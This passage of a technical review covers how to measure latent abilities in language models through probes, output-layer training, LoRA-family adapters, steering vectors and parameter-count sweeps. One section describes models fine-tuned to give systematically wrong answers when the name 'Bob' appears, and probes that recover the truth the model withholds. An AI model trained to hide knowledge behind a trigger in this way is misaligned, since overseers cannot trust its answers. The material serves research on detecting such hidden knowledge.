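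where $x$ are the activations, $y$ the labels and $\theta_i$ the probe after training on the first $t_i$ labels.

Suppose 1,000 yes-or-no labels are split into blocks that end at labels 100, 400 and 1,000. The first 100 labels take one bit each to encode. If the probe gives every correct label a probability of 0.8 in the second block and 0.95 in the third, those blocks take 300 × 0.322 = 97 bits and 600 × 0.074 = 44 bits, for a total of 241 bits. For a harder property, the probe might still give each label a probability of 0.5 in the second block and reach 0.8 only in the third, for a total of 100 + 300 + 193 = 593 bits. After training on all 1,000 labels, the two probes might be equally accurate, but the probe for the harder property needed more data to reach that accuracy.

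Voita and Titov's probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%) when trained on ELMo's lowest layer, whose vectors don't depend on context. Codelength was correctly shorter for the real tags, at 173,000 bits compared with 302,000 for the random ones. Across ten probe designs, the tasks were ranked incorrectly eight times by accuracy and never by codelength.

Voita and Titov also used a variational code, which directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and prunes unnecessary ones. Judging by the layer sizes after pruning, the probe for real tags kept about 17,000 weights and the one for random tags about 127,000. Donoway and colleagues' excess description length derives from this kind of measure, while program length covers everything needed to adapt the model.

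### Accuracy against complexity

Pimentel's group objects that a code that includes a probe's weights depends on a prior, which an experimenter can choose to favour some probes over others. They prefer to show the whole trade-off between accuracy and complexity. For each representation, they train many probes of varying complexity and keep those that no other probe beats on both accuracy and simplicity. These probes form a curve called the Pareto frontier.

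Requiring only that a probe be simple gives absurd results. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, vectors that only identify the word, and others that ignore context, beat the language model BERT on part-of-speech labelling at every level of probe complexity, measured by the size of the probe's weight matrix. This is mostly because of the task. A lookup table of words and their usual tags already gets 86% in English, so a language model can add little.

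On a harder task, working out the grammatical structure of whole sentences, BERT did much better than the simpler representations in English. The area under its frontier was 0.57, compared with 0.40 for fastText, the best of the others. BERT also led in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but not in Marathi. The choice of task may therefore matter more than the choice of probe when measuring latent capabilities.

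### Models trained to give wrong answers

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested probes on models whose knowledge they had controlled. They fine-tuned eight models on each of twelve sets of two-choice questions. The training answers were correct when the prompt contained the name Alice and followed a systematic error when it contained Bob. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

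They trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones, where the correct answer and the model's trained output differ. A probe trained to report Bob's errors gave the lower baseline, with an AUROC of 0.53, and a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts gave the upper one, at 0.87. The best method reached 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap. When only the name changed between training and testing, the best method recovered 89%.

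The choice of layer made a large difference. Probes on middle layers usually kept tracking the truth when the name changed, but some on later layers tracked what the model was about to write. In Alice's contexts the two coincide, so the training data doesn't determine which one a probe will track. A probe that takes the difference between the average activations for true and false examples scored about as well as logistic regression (0.69 and 0.68 of the gap), but its direction had far more causal influence on the model's output.

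This is good evidence that a probe can recover an answer a model has learned not to give. It is weaker evidence about models in general, because the fine-tuning rewarded correct answers whenever Alice's name appeared.

### Facts that models encode but do not state

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for hidden knowledge in three ordinary models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They asked about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. Another language model judged which answers were correct. If the dataset's correct answer was not among the samples, they added it by hand.

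Gekhman's group defines a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of correct and incorrect answers in which the correct answer gets the higher score. The score can come from the model's output, for instance the probability that it writes the answer or that it replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. It can also come from a linear probe on the model's activations after it reads the question and the answer. The group trained the probe on separate questions, mostly ones the model could already answer, so that the probe would learn to detect correctness without learning the facts in the test.

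One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. The two correct and four incorrect candidates form eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Gemma's probability of writing each answer ranked three of the pairs correctly, its probability of replying "True" ranked five, and the probe ranked all eight. However, the probe's highest score, for "Volvo Buses", was only 0.465, so a cut-off of 0.5 would have rejected every candidate. The probe succeeded at comparing answers, which is a weaker result than identifying whether each one is correct.

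Across the three models, the probe measured an average of 40% more knowledge than the best outside score. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. The share was 7.2% when counting only questions where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%.

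Using the probe to pick from the sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy rose to 32.0% when the correct answer was always among the candidates, so much of the hidden knowledge was useful only when the correct answer was supplied.

By their definition, knowledge is hidden only if the probe beats every possible outside score, and they could test only a few. A better prompt might have closed some of the gap. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) give some reason to think so in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, which doesn't use a probe. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it when given the text that originally preceded it. They counted it as known only if the model could answer four differently worded questions, two of which reversed the direction of the fact.

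GPT-5 and Gemini 3, which newer models have since overtaken, encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. Across the models tested, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known. The definitions widen the gap somewhat, because a fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on either of two tasks, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. Still, Calderon and colleagues plausibly suggest that some knowledge that appears accessible only through the model's internals may show up in its answers in the right context. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tests for such failures with even less computation, by supplying the first token of the correct answer and comparing the result with that of wrong first tokens.

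*LUMOS* (2026) points to another gap in these studies. Researchers rarely check what a model saw in training, so they cannot tell whether it failed to learn a fact or learned it but failed to express it.

### Training only the output layer

A language model's output layer is much like a large linear probe. It multiplies the last activation vector $h$ by a matrix $W$ to get a score for every possible next token. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, use this layer to define superficial knowledge. They freeze everything below it, replace $W$ with $W + \Delta W$, and train $\Delta W$ to imitate the token probabilities of a chat-trained version of the same model. They count whatever this change brings out as superficial, because the frozen layers still process any given text in the same way.

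Changing the output layer recovered the full effect of chat training in Llama 2 on tests of harmful and toxic requests. On GSM8K, it raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 3.7% to 14.0%, compared with 23.0% for the chat version, and the 13-billion-parameter model's from 6.6% to 22.6%, compared with 32.4%. Averaged over the two models, this was 58% of the gain from chat training. In one problem, the modified model laid out the steps properly but added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694. Chen and colleagues conclude that reasoning needs deeper changes.

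Vergara-Browne's group replies that there is "no reason" to restrict superficiality to linearly encoded knowledge. They trained only the output layer of Olmo3-7B on GSM8K and found that other methods reached higher accuracy with much less added information. The size of the matrix helps explain why. For the smaller Llama 2 model, $\Delta W$ has 32,000 × 4,096 entries, or about 131 million. Morris and colleagues, by contrast, got their large gain on GSM8K from 13 parameters that acted inside a different model. A change confined to the last step can therefore be much larger than one spread through the computation.

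Linear access is still relevant because the output layer is itself linear, so the model could immediately use any information that a linear formula can extract from the last activation vector. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) argues that constraints in the architecture explain why linear readouts succeed so often. But a model need not store everything linearly. Pimentel's group cites work showing that BERT often represents a word's position along a spiral.

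Chen's test helps show where a change must act, but it is a poor test of whether the model already had the ability. If a change to the output layer fails, a small change to an earlier layer may succeed. Even a successful output-layer change affects more than wording, because each token the model writes becomes part of its next input. For example, starting an answer with "To find" instead of a heading mark can lead the frozen layers to work step by step when they otherwise would not have.

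### From labels to actions

Probes suit abilities whose result is a label or a choice between candidates, such as recognizing a true statement or recalling a fact. Some of these judgements are fairly sophisticated. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) found that models' activations contained more information about the novelty of research ideas during reasoning than during the response. *Structured but Silent* (2026) cites evidence that a linear probe can detect whether a request calls for a tool before the model writes anything. But results on one dataset may not carry over to another. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes earlier work in which signals of factual accuracy generalized poorly between tasks.

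Using a tool well takes much more than detecting that a request needs one. In a long task, such as finding and fixing a bug in a large program, each action changes the model's next input, and the model has to detect and correct its own mistakes. A probe reads one state at a time and takes no actions. It might predict whether an attempt will succeed, but only for a model that already makes successful attempts.

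Ranking candidates does not solve this problem. Gekhman and colleagues could add a missing answer by hand because it was only a name. To do the same for a fifty-step plan, an evaluator would already need a working plan. To find out whether a model can produce one, the evaluator has to change the model and let it act.

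## Adapters and LoRA at every size down to one parameter

An adapter is any small trained module attached to a frozen model. Houlsby and colleagues introduced bottleneck adapters in 2019. These are small two-layer networks placed between the model's own layers, where they compress each activation vector to a few numbers and expand it again. The extra layers slow the finished model down, which *LoRA-XS* (Bałazy, Banaei and colleagues, 2024) gives as a reason to prefer LoRA.

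### LoRA and its floor

Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices. A matrix $W$ with $d_{\text{out}}$ rows and $d_{\text{in}}$ columns turns a vector of $d_{\text{in}}$ numbers into one of $d_{\text{out}}$ numbers. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes $W$ and adds the product of two thin trained matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d_{\text{out}} \times r}, \quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times d_{\text{in}}}$$

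The experimenter chooses the rank $r$ and the scaling constant $\alpha$. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model. Afterwards the product can be added into $W$ for good, and the adapted model runs as fast as the original. $B$ has $r\,d_{\text{out}}$ entries and $A$ has $r\,d_{\text{in}}$, so the count per matrix is

$$k_{\text{LoRA}} = r\,(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}})$$

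A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries. LoRA at rank 8 trains 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 parameters for it, or 0.4% as many.

At rank 1, the lowest possible, $A$ is a single row and $B$ a single column. Rank 1 still takes one parameter for every input and every output of each matrix. Qwen2.5-7B, whose chat-trained version produced the 13-parameter result, has 28 layers with seven large matrices each, four in the attention part and three in the feed-forward part (the MLP). The inputs and outputs of those seven add up to 90,112, so rank 1 takes 28 × 90,112, or about 2.5 million parameters. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a figure of about 3 million for Llama-3.1-8B. To train fewer parameters than this, an experimenter has to freeze the thin matrices too.

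### LoRA-XS and TinyLoRA

LoRA-XS takes its thin matrices from $W$ itself. Singular value decomposition rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads the input along one direction and writes to the output along another, with a certain strength. LoRA-XS keeps the $r$ strongest pieces, freezes them, and trains only a small square matrix $R$ between them:

$$W' = W + U_r \Sigma_r R V_r^\top, \qquad R \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times r}$$

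The columns of $V_r$ are the input directions, the columns of $U_r$ are the output directions, and $\Sigma_r$ holds their strengths. Training $R$ changes how these directions are connected, so that input along one of the matrix's strong directions can produce output along a different one. This takes $r^2$ trainable parameters per matrix, regardless of the model's width.

Bałazy and colleagues give a rough argument for these directions. If fine-tuning pushes the weights in much the same directions as pre-training did, then the best small set to search for the update is the strongest directions in $W$, which pre-training built up. In their tests, singular vectors beat random ones on several language tasks but made little difference on sentiment classification. The assumption about fine-tuning is close to the hypothesis that a parameter count is meant to test. If a model already has an ability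 that depends on weaker directions, LoRA-XS could still give a large count for it.

TinyLoRA, the method of Morris and colleagues, replaces $R$ with a mixture of fixed random matrices $P_i$ and trains only the $u$ mixing weights:

$$W' = W + U_r \Sigma_r \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big) V_r^\top$$

With $u = 1$, the single number $v_1$ sets the strength and sign of one random update that was fixed beforehand. Several matrices can also share the same $v$. If $n$ layers have $m$ adapted matrices each, and every group of $n_{\text{tie}}$ matrices shares one vector, the total number of trainable parameters is $nmu/n_{\text{tie}}$. When all the matrices share a vector of length one, the model has one trainable parameter. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the same formula for a different purpose, relying on the small size of the update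 to prove bounds on performance on new problems.

These are the counts for the example matrix and for all 196 matrices of Qwen2.5-7B:

| Change | One 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Every entry | 16,777,216 | 6.5 billion |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 65,536 | 20,185,088 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 8,192 | 2,523,136 |
| LoRA-XS, rank 8 | 64 | 12,544 |
| LoRA-XS, rank 1 | 1 | 196 |
| TinyLoRA, u = 1, no sharing | 1 | 196 |
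| TinyLoRA, u = 1, shared by all | 1 | 1 |

The figure of 196 is one number per adapted matrix, with seven matrices in each of 28 layers. The same rule gives the 252 that Morris and colleagues report for Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers. Their other small sizes are consistent with sharing each number among several matrices. One number for every four matrices gives 49 for the 28-layer model and 63 for Qwen2.5-3B, and one for every sixteen gives 13 and 16, after rounding up.

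A parameter count can also include redundant parameters. Morris and colleagues report using a frozen rank of 2 in all their main experiments. The mixture of $P_i$ is then a 2 by 2 matrix with four entries, so having more than four mixing weights per adapted matrix adds no new possible updates. Yet their larger parameter counts for the 7B model, 6,272 and 100,352, work out to 32 and 512 per adapted matrix. Either those runs used a higher frozen rank or most of their parameters were redundant.

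LoRA-XS at higher ranks covers sizes between 12,544 and 2.5 million parameters. At rank 64 it has 802,816 parameters in this model. A sweep from millions of parameters down to one therefore switches methods at least once, and a jump in the score at that point may come from the switch. Running both methods at roughly the same size, such as LoRA at rank 1 and LoRA-XS at rank 112, would separate the effect of the method from that of the parameter count.

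### Training a random subset of the weights

Another family adds no module. The experimenter picks $k$ of the model's own weights at random and lets training change only those:

$$\theta' = \theta + m \odot \delta$$

Here $m$ is a list with $k$ ones and zeros everywhere else, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* used randomly chosen parameters. Because $k$ can be any number from 1 to the total number of weights in the model, a sweep over sizes can use the same family of methods throughout.

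As with any family, the weights to train must be chosen before training on the task. Picking the weights that full fine-tuning changes could make the count misleadingly small. Morris and colleagues cite evidence that RL changes fairly few weights even when all of them can change.

### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a list of $d$ trained numbers that the experimenter adds to the activations at the end of a layer, the same list for every token of every input:

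$$h_\ell' = h_\ell + s_\ell$$

One vector per layer takes $Ld$ parameters in a model with $L$ layers of width $d$, which is 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 for Llama-3.1-8B. A constant added to a layer's output is a bias, and the older method BitFit trains only the biases a model already has.

Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, used RL to train one vector per layer on four models and two mathematics datasets. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 1.1% to 70.4% on GSM8K, compared with 74.2% for LoRA at rank 4 and 76.5% for full fine-tuning. Across the eight combinations of model and dataset, when training and testing used the same dataset, the vectors recovered 80% to 116% of the gap between the base model and full fine-tuning. LoRA did not always close the remaining gap, although the paper states that it did. On the MATH dataset, for example, Llama-3.1-8B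 reached 24.3% with LoRA and 27.4% with full fine-tuning.

Sinii and colleagues conclude that the models already had the reasoning skills. This conclusion relies on their working assumption that a steering vector can amplify features the network already has but cannot create new ones. The assumption is reasonable for a constant vector, but the experiment does not test it. The starting scores are also suspiciously low. A solution was rewarded only if the correct answer appeared in a box, so some of the gain probably came from the models learning to put their answers in a box.

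*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by much the same group, gives a better idea of what such vectors do. The researchers trained vectors at single layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and averaged the model's scores on six mathematics benchmarks. The model sampled each token from its predicted probabilities in every row except the second.

| Change | Trained parameters | Average score (%) |
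|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 14.3 |
| None, always taking the most probable token | 0 | 24.8 |
| Vector at the last layer | 3,584 | 29.4 |
| Vector at the best single layer | 3,584 | 40.1 |
| Vectors at all 28 layers | 100,352 | 42.9 |
| Full fine-tuning | 7.6 billion | 43.8 |

The last-layer vector mostly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". When the researchers put that word at the end of the prompt, the untrained model gained 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of what the vector had added and over a third of the gain from full fine-tuning. Switching from random sampling to always choosing the most probable token recovers a similar share. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, that switch alone raises the average from 11.7% to 21.5%, two-thirds of the way to the 26.4% reached by full fine-tuning. An experimenter who measures improvement from the randomly sampled score would therefore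 credit the trained vectors with gains that a different decoding setting produces without any training.

The rest of the gain is harder to explain away. A vector at a middle layer did much better than one at the last layer with the same number of parameters, presumably because later layers could build on it. Vectors trained on Llama-3.1-8B also gave the chat-trained version of that model 74% of the improvement that its own vectors produced, which suggests that the two models share the relevant directions. But transfer was uneven, and vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse.

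### Does low rank limit learning?

If low rank itself limits a model's performance, a failure with a small adapter is weak evidence about the model's latent abilities. The evidence for such a limit was strongest in 2024, when *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes et al., 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B. After supervised training on about 100,000 coding exercises and answers, the model solved 35.8% of a set of programming problems with rank 16, 41.7% with rank 64 and 49.8% with rank 256, compared with 49.7% with full fine-tuning. After training on 20 billion tokens of raw code, it solved only 22.4% even with rank 256, compared with 26.3% with full fine-tuning. Rank 256 needed all 20 billion tokens to reach about the level that full fine-tuning reached with 4 billion.

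Biderman and colleagues also found that, in the raw-code runs, the weight changes made by full fine-tuning had a rank 10 to 100 times that of a typical LoRA. This does not prove that the task needs such a high rank because, as they point out, low-rank solutions may exist that full fine-tuning does not usually find.

*LoRA Without Regret* explains most of this pattern by comparing the adapter's size with the amount there is to learn. In SFT, the loss with a low-rank LoRA at first fell as fast as it did with full fine-tuning, then fell more slowly, and the slowdown began sooner at lower ranks. Thinking Machines describe this as the adapter running out of capacity. In RL on mathematics problems, rank 1 did as well as full fine-tuning.

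Their explanation for the RL result is that each attempted solution gives the model about one bit of information, which is whether the solution was right. One of their runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so the model could absorb at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter has about 3 million parameters. This explains why rank 1 is enough, but we can't use it to predict how much smaller the adapter could be, because most of those bits may be unnecessary for the task. An exception that matters for latent abilities is that a model that never gets a problem right receives no signal and learns nothing.

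A sweep over adapter sizes should report the training method and the amount of data with each result. If a low-rank adapter fails after SFT on a large dataset, it may have lacked the capacity to store the details of the data, even if the ability itself needs few parameters. A failure under RL may mean only that the starting model never produced a correct answer.

LoRA's performance also depends on which matrices it is applied to. Thinking Machines found that LoRA on the attention matrices alone, with 250 million parameters, did worse than LoRA on the feed-forward matrices alone, with 240 million. Restricting LoRA to attention, as many early papers did, could therefore inflate the estimate of how many parameters a capability needs.

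LoRA and full fine-tuning can reach the same score while changing a model's weights in different ways. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that LoRA adds strong new directions to weight matrices, unlike any in the pre-trained matrices, which full fine-tuning almost never does. They call these intruder dimensions. In one Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics with rank 256, they shrank the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its size. Accuracy on the task fell by 0.1%, while a third of the damage to the model's general language modelling disappeared. Some of what an adapter learns is thus unnecessary for the score and harmful elsewhere. LoRA usually does less of this damage than full fine-tuning, but it did more at high learning rates. An evaluator who wants the smallest change that brings out one ability without affecting the rest of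 the model therefore has to test more than that ability.

### Retuning at every size

LoRA at rank 128 can represent every update that rank 8 can, because the extra rows and columns can stay at zero. If the score drops as the rank rises, the cause must be in the training, whether overfitting, instability or poorly chosen settings. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports an extreme case from RL on Qwen3-8B, where the score fell from 78.1% at rank 8 to 73.1% at rank 64 and 4.7% at rank 128. Each figure comes from a single random seed.

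Small differences between ranks may be noise. In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with RL at five ranks, with the other settings fixed. The average score over six benchmarks was highest at rank 16 (48.9%) and lowest at rank 64 (47.0%). Two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so three or four more correct answers on them would make up the difference.

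The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and using the same one for every LoRA rank can by itself create a false pattern in the results. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) studies how a trait such as a fondness for cats passes from one model to another through training data. An earlier comparison had used one learning rate for all ranks and found that the trait passed on best at middle ranks. When the learning rate was tuned separately for each rank, the trait passed on best at the lowest ranks, which had barely picked it up before because they needed a much higher rate.

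No simple rule predicts the learning rate adjustment. Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times that for full fine-tuning and changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512. At rank 1 it was lower, the opposite of the cat experiment. The constant $\alpha$ complicates this because LoRA multiplies the update by $\alpha/r$, which shrinks as the rank grows. Biderman and colleagues found that high ranks did well only with $\alpha$ set to twice the rank, and that raising the learning rate did not make up for a low $\alpha$. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) found that a higher learning rate nearly did make up for it. High-rank LoRA scored 76.6% on GSM8K with $\alpha = 256$, and 76.1% with $\alpha = 16$ and a learning rate five times higher.

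Comparisons between kinds of adapter also depend on how well each one's learning rate is tuned. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, retested nine variants that had reported large improvements over plain LoRA. Once each method had its own well-tuned learning rate, the peak results of the nine variants and plain LoRA were within 1–2% of one another. A sweep down to one parameter therefore needs a new learning-rate search for every adapter family at every size, over a range wide enough that the best rate is not at its edge.

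## Running the sweep and finding the smallest sufficient size

A sweep trains changes of many sizes to one frozen model on one task and looks for the smallest that reaches the target score. At several points in the procedure, a careless choice can shift the parameter count by a factor of ten or more.

### Task, endpoints and sizes

The experimenter first fixes the training and test problems, the wording of the prompt, the rule for extracting an answer, the sampling method, the maximum length of a reply and the target score. In their GSM8K runs, Morris and colleagues rewarded only exact matches with the answer key and let the model write up to 4,096 tokens. Models with more trained parameters tended to write longer solutions, and a tight limit would cut those off. An experimenter who chooses the target score after seeing the results can pick one that gives the ranking of models they prefer.

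The next step is to measure the two endpoints, the untrained score and the fully fine-tuned score, with the same code and settings as the small runs. Full fine-tuning needs its own search for a good learning rate, because a poorly tuned comparison run scores too low and makes every small change look better. The size of the test also limits precision. With 1,000 test problems, a score of 91% has a standard error of about 0.9 points. That is less than 5% of the gap if full fine-tuning adds 20 points, but about a quarter of the gap if it adds 3.5. When the gap is that small, it is better to find a harder test.

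Sizes should be spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. Starting at 1 and multiplying by 4 each time, for example, reaches 262,144 in ten sizes. The spacing limits how precisely a sweep can locate the count. In their main table, Morris and colleagues jump from 392 parameters to 6,272 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, so their estimate of a count between those sizes could be off by up to a factor of 16. Running a coarse sweep first, then adding sizes around the point where performance crosses the threshold, saves a lot of computing.

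The same number of parameters can also be arranged in different ways, and a sweep that uses a poor arrangement will give too high a count. With TinyLoRA, Morris and colleagues found that small models generally did better when each matrix had its own trained number than when several matrices shared a longer list of them. When matrices had to share, sharing among those at a similar depth worked better than sharing among those of the same type.

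### Learning rates and seeds

Morris and colleagues retuned the learning rate at each size by trying seven rates between $10^{-7}$ and $2 \times 10^{-4}$ and keeping the best one, averaging over three random seeds. With ten sizes, that design takes 10 × 7 × 3 = 210 training runs. At roughly 90,000 solutions per run on GSM8K, the model would write about 19 million solutions. Trying every rate with one seed and repeating only the best two or three takes fewer runs. With either plan, the experimenter should choose the rate using problems held back from the training set, because the highest of seven noisy test scores is on average too high.

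A seed determines the arbitrary choices in a run, such as the order of the problems and the solutions the model samples. If the method trains along random directions, the seed may determine those too. Averages over seeds can be misleading. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that results across seeds sometimes formed two clusters, one good and one bad. Depending on the seed, performance could rise smoothly with scale or jump suddenly. They argue that apparent breakthroughs come from a gradual change in the probability that a run ends up in the good cluster.

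Their subject was sudden gains as models get larger, but an adapter sweep could run into the same problem. Suppose that with 50 trained parameters, 30% of runs reach 90% and the rest stay at 76%. The average is about 80%, a score that no run gets. An experimenter who runs three seeds will see all of them stay at 76% about a third of the time (0.7³ = 0.34) and will conclude that 50 parameters are too few.

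This is a reason to publish every run and to state whether the count refers to the best run or a typical one. The best run gives the tightest upper bound on the minimal parameter count, but a typical run is a better guide to what someone who can make only one attempt would get.

### Fitting a curve and reading the count

The simplest way to read the count is to take the smallest tested size that reached the target. This wastes most of the data, and one lucky run can decide the answer. Fitting a curve to the recovered gap at every size uses all the runs. A logistic curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off, can be written as

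$$G(k) = \frac{1}{1 + (k_{50}/k)^{\,b}}$$

where $k$ is the number of trained parameters, $k_{50}$ is the size that recovers half the gap, and $b$ sets the steepness. It is logistic in the logarithm of $k$. Solving for the size that recovers a fraction $q$ of the gap gives

$$k_q = k_{50}\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/b}$$

so the count for 80% is $k_{50} \times 4^{1/b}$, and the count for 95% is $k_{50} \times 19^{1/b}$.

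*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) provides the broadest evidence for a curve of this kind. It treats elicitation as fine-tuning with a tight limit on information, which it imposes by training only a few randomly chosen parameters. Training as few as 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap between a pre-trained model and the same model after full fine-tuning. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands. A logistic curve fitted the relationship between the number of trained parameters and the share of the gap recovered. The pattern held across task formats, subject areas, model families and model sizes. It also held for reasoning models and when more computation was spent on answering.

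In the study's deliberately simplified explanation, each trained parameter helps encode a way to reach knowledge the model already has. This would account for the early gains, since a few parameters could be enough to steer the model towards roughly the right behaviour. However, the 50% figure is a best case, so 100 parameters presumably recover much less on some tasks.

These figures imply a shallow curve. Suppose, for example, that 100 parameters recover 50% of the gap and 10,000 recover 95%. Then $19^{1/b} = 100$, so $b$ is about 0.64 and recovering 80% takes about 870 parameters. Recovering 90% takes nearly a thousand times as many parameters as recovering 10%.

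On a curve this shallow, small errors in the score cause large errors in the count. If the measured recovery is off by up to 5 percentage points, the count for 80% could be anywhere from about 560 to 1,500. At 95%, an error of 3 points gives a range of 4,600 to 44,000. The count is therefore much easier to measure for a target of around 80% than for one near the ceiling.

The experimenter can estimate the uncertainty in the count by resampling the seeds and test problems with replacement, refitting the curve and reading off $k_q$ again. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the values gives a reasonable interval. The report should include this interval, the largest size that failed, the family of changes and the training method. The interval covers only sampling error, and the count remains an upper bound.

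### Reinforcement learning against supervised fine-tuning

The effect of the training method is clearest in the GSM8K sweep behind the 13-parameter result. Morris and colleagues trained the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with both methods:

| Trained parameters | RL (%) | SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76 | 76 |
| 13 | 91 | 83 |
| 120 | 95 | 84 |

With RL, training a single parameter raised the score by about 4 points. Training 120 parameters and training 10,000 both gave a score of 95%, so 120 were enough for nearly all the gain. Morris and colleagues describe the 120-parameter result as 95% of the total improvement, which implies that full fine-tuning reached about 96%. Training 13 parameters produced three-quarters of that improvement with RL and about a third with SFT.

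SFT worked best with at least a million trained parameters, and Morris and colleagues estimate that it needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL. An evaluator who ran the sweep with SFT alone could therefore conclude that this model needs a large update to gain an ability that RL unlocks by training 13 parameters.

They hypothesize that SFT does worse because the training methods differ in how many bits the model has to absorb. Given what the model already predicts, encoding a written solution takes $-\log_2 \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ bits. If the model gives each token of a 100-token solution a probability of one half, the solution takes 100 bits. Some of those bits concern how to solve the problem, but many concern wording and layout, and nothing in the data distinguishes them.

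In RL, the model writes the solutions itself, so their text contains no new information about how to do the task. The useful signal is in the rewards. For $n$ attempts at a problem, it is at most

$$n\,H(R), \qquad H(R) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the chance that an attempt is right. With four attempts and $p = 0.76$, this is 3.2 bits. The model also writes new attempts on every pass through the data. Features that help it get the right answer go with higher rewards time after time, while irrelevant features vary from one attempt to the next and tend to cancel out. A very small adapter can then use its few numbers for what earns the reward.

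The argument is plausible, but this comparison changes two things at once. SFT gives a signal for every token, and it also trains on text the model didn't write. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the results might differ if SFT used the model's own outputs.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* provides some evidence on which of the two matters. It uses RL to train a teacher, which is the same model with a much larger adapter. In the next step, called on-policy distillation, a student with a TinyLoRA adapter writes its own solutions, and the teacher's probabilities provide a signal for every token. On mathematics, this gave training rewards about 10% higher than applying RL directly to the small adapter for the same number of steps. A dense signal is therefore not a handicap in itself, and part of SFT's disadvantage may come from imitating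 text the model didn't write. However, the student had 3,984 trained parameters, and the result might be different at 13.

Other work also suggests that RL changes a model's weights in a simple way. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) tracked how the weights moved during RL on mathematics problems. Keeping only the movement along a single direction in each weight matrix preserved most of the gain in test scores. The paper's method estimates that direction from the first 15–20% of a training run and extrapolates along it. On the MATH test set, this matched or beat full training for all three models tried.

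Using one number per matrix gives about as many parameters as TinyLoRA's 196-parameter setting. However, this count is not another measurement of the minimum, because the directions come from the RL run itself, whereas TinyLoRA fixes its directions before training.

### Larger models, and Qwen against Llama

Morris and colleagues found that larger models in the Qwen2.5-Instruct family needed fewer trained parameters to reach 95% of their best score. The smallest updates improved only the larger models. The researchers suggest that models with trillions of parameters might be trainable for many tasks with only a handful of trained parameters, but this extrapolates far beyond the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models in their main table.

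Part of this trend may come from the target. Like the older 90% rule, it is easier for larger models to reach because they usually start closer to their ceiling. On GSM8K in the main table, the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model passes the 95% threshold without any training, so its count is zero. The 3-billion-parameter model goes from 76.0% to 87.0%, which puts its threshold at 82.7%. The smallest tested size that reaches this is 63 parameters.

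The trend persists when the recovered gap replaces that threshold. On the average of six mathematics benchmarks, the larger model recovered 66% of its gap with 13 parameters, while the smaller model recovered only 29% with 16. The larger model recovered 62% with 49 parameters, and the smaller model recovered 47% with 63.

*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* found a similar effect with a different method. It fine-tuned models on 29 worked solutions written by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct recovered much of the reasoning performance, but the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions gained little or got worse. The smaller models' validation loss still improved, so a sweep that used a loss threshold might have counted them as successes. A rank-1 LoRA with about 10 million trainable parameters, 0.03% as many as full fine-tuning,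 also produced large gains in the 32-billion-parameter model.

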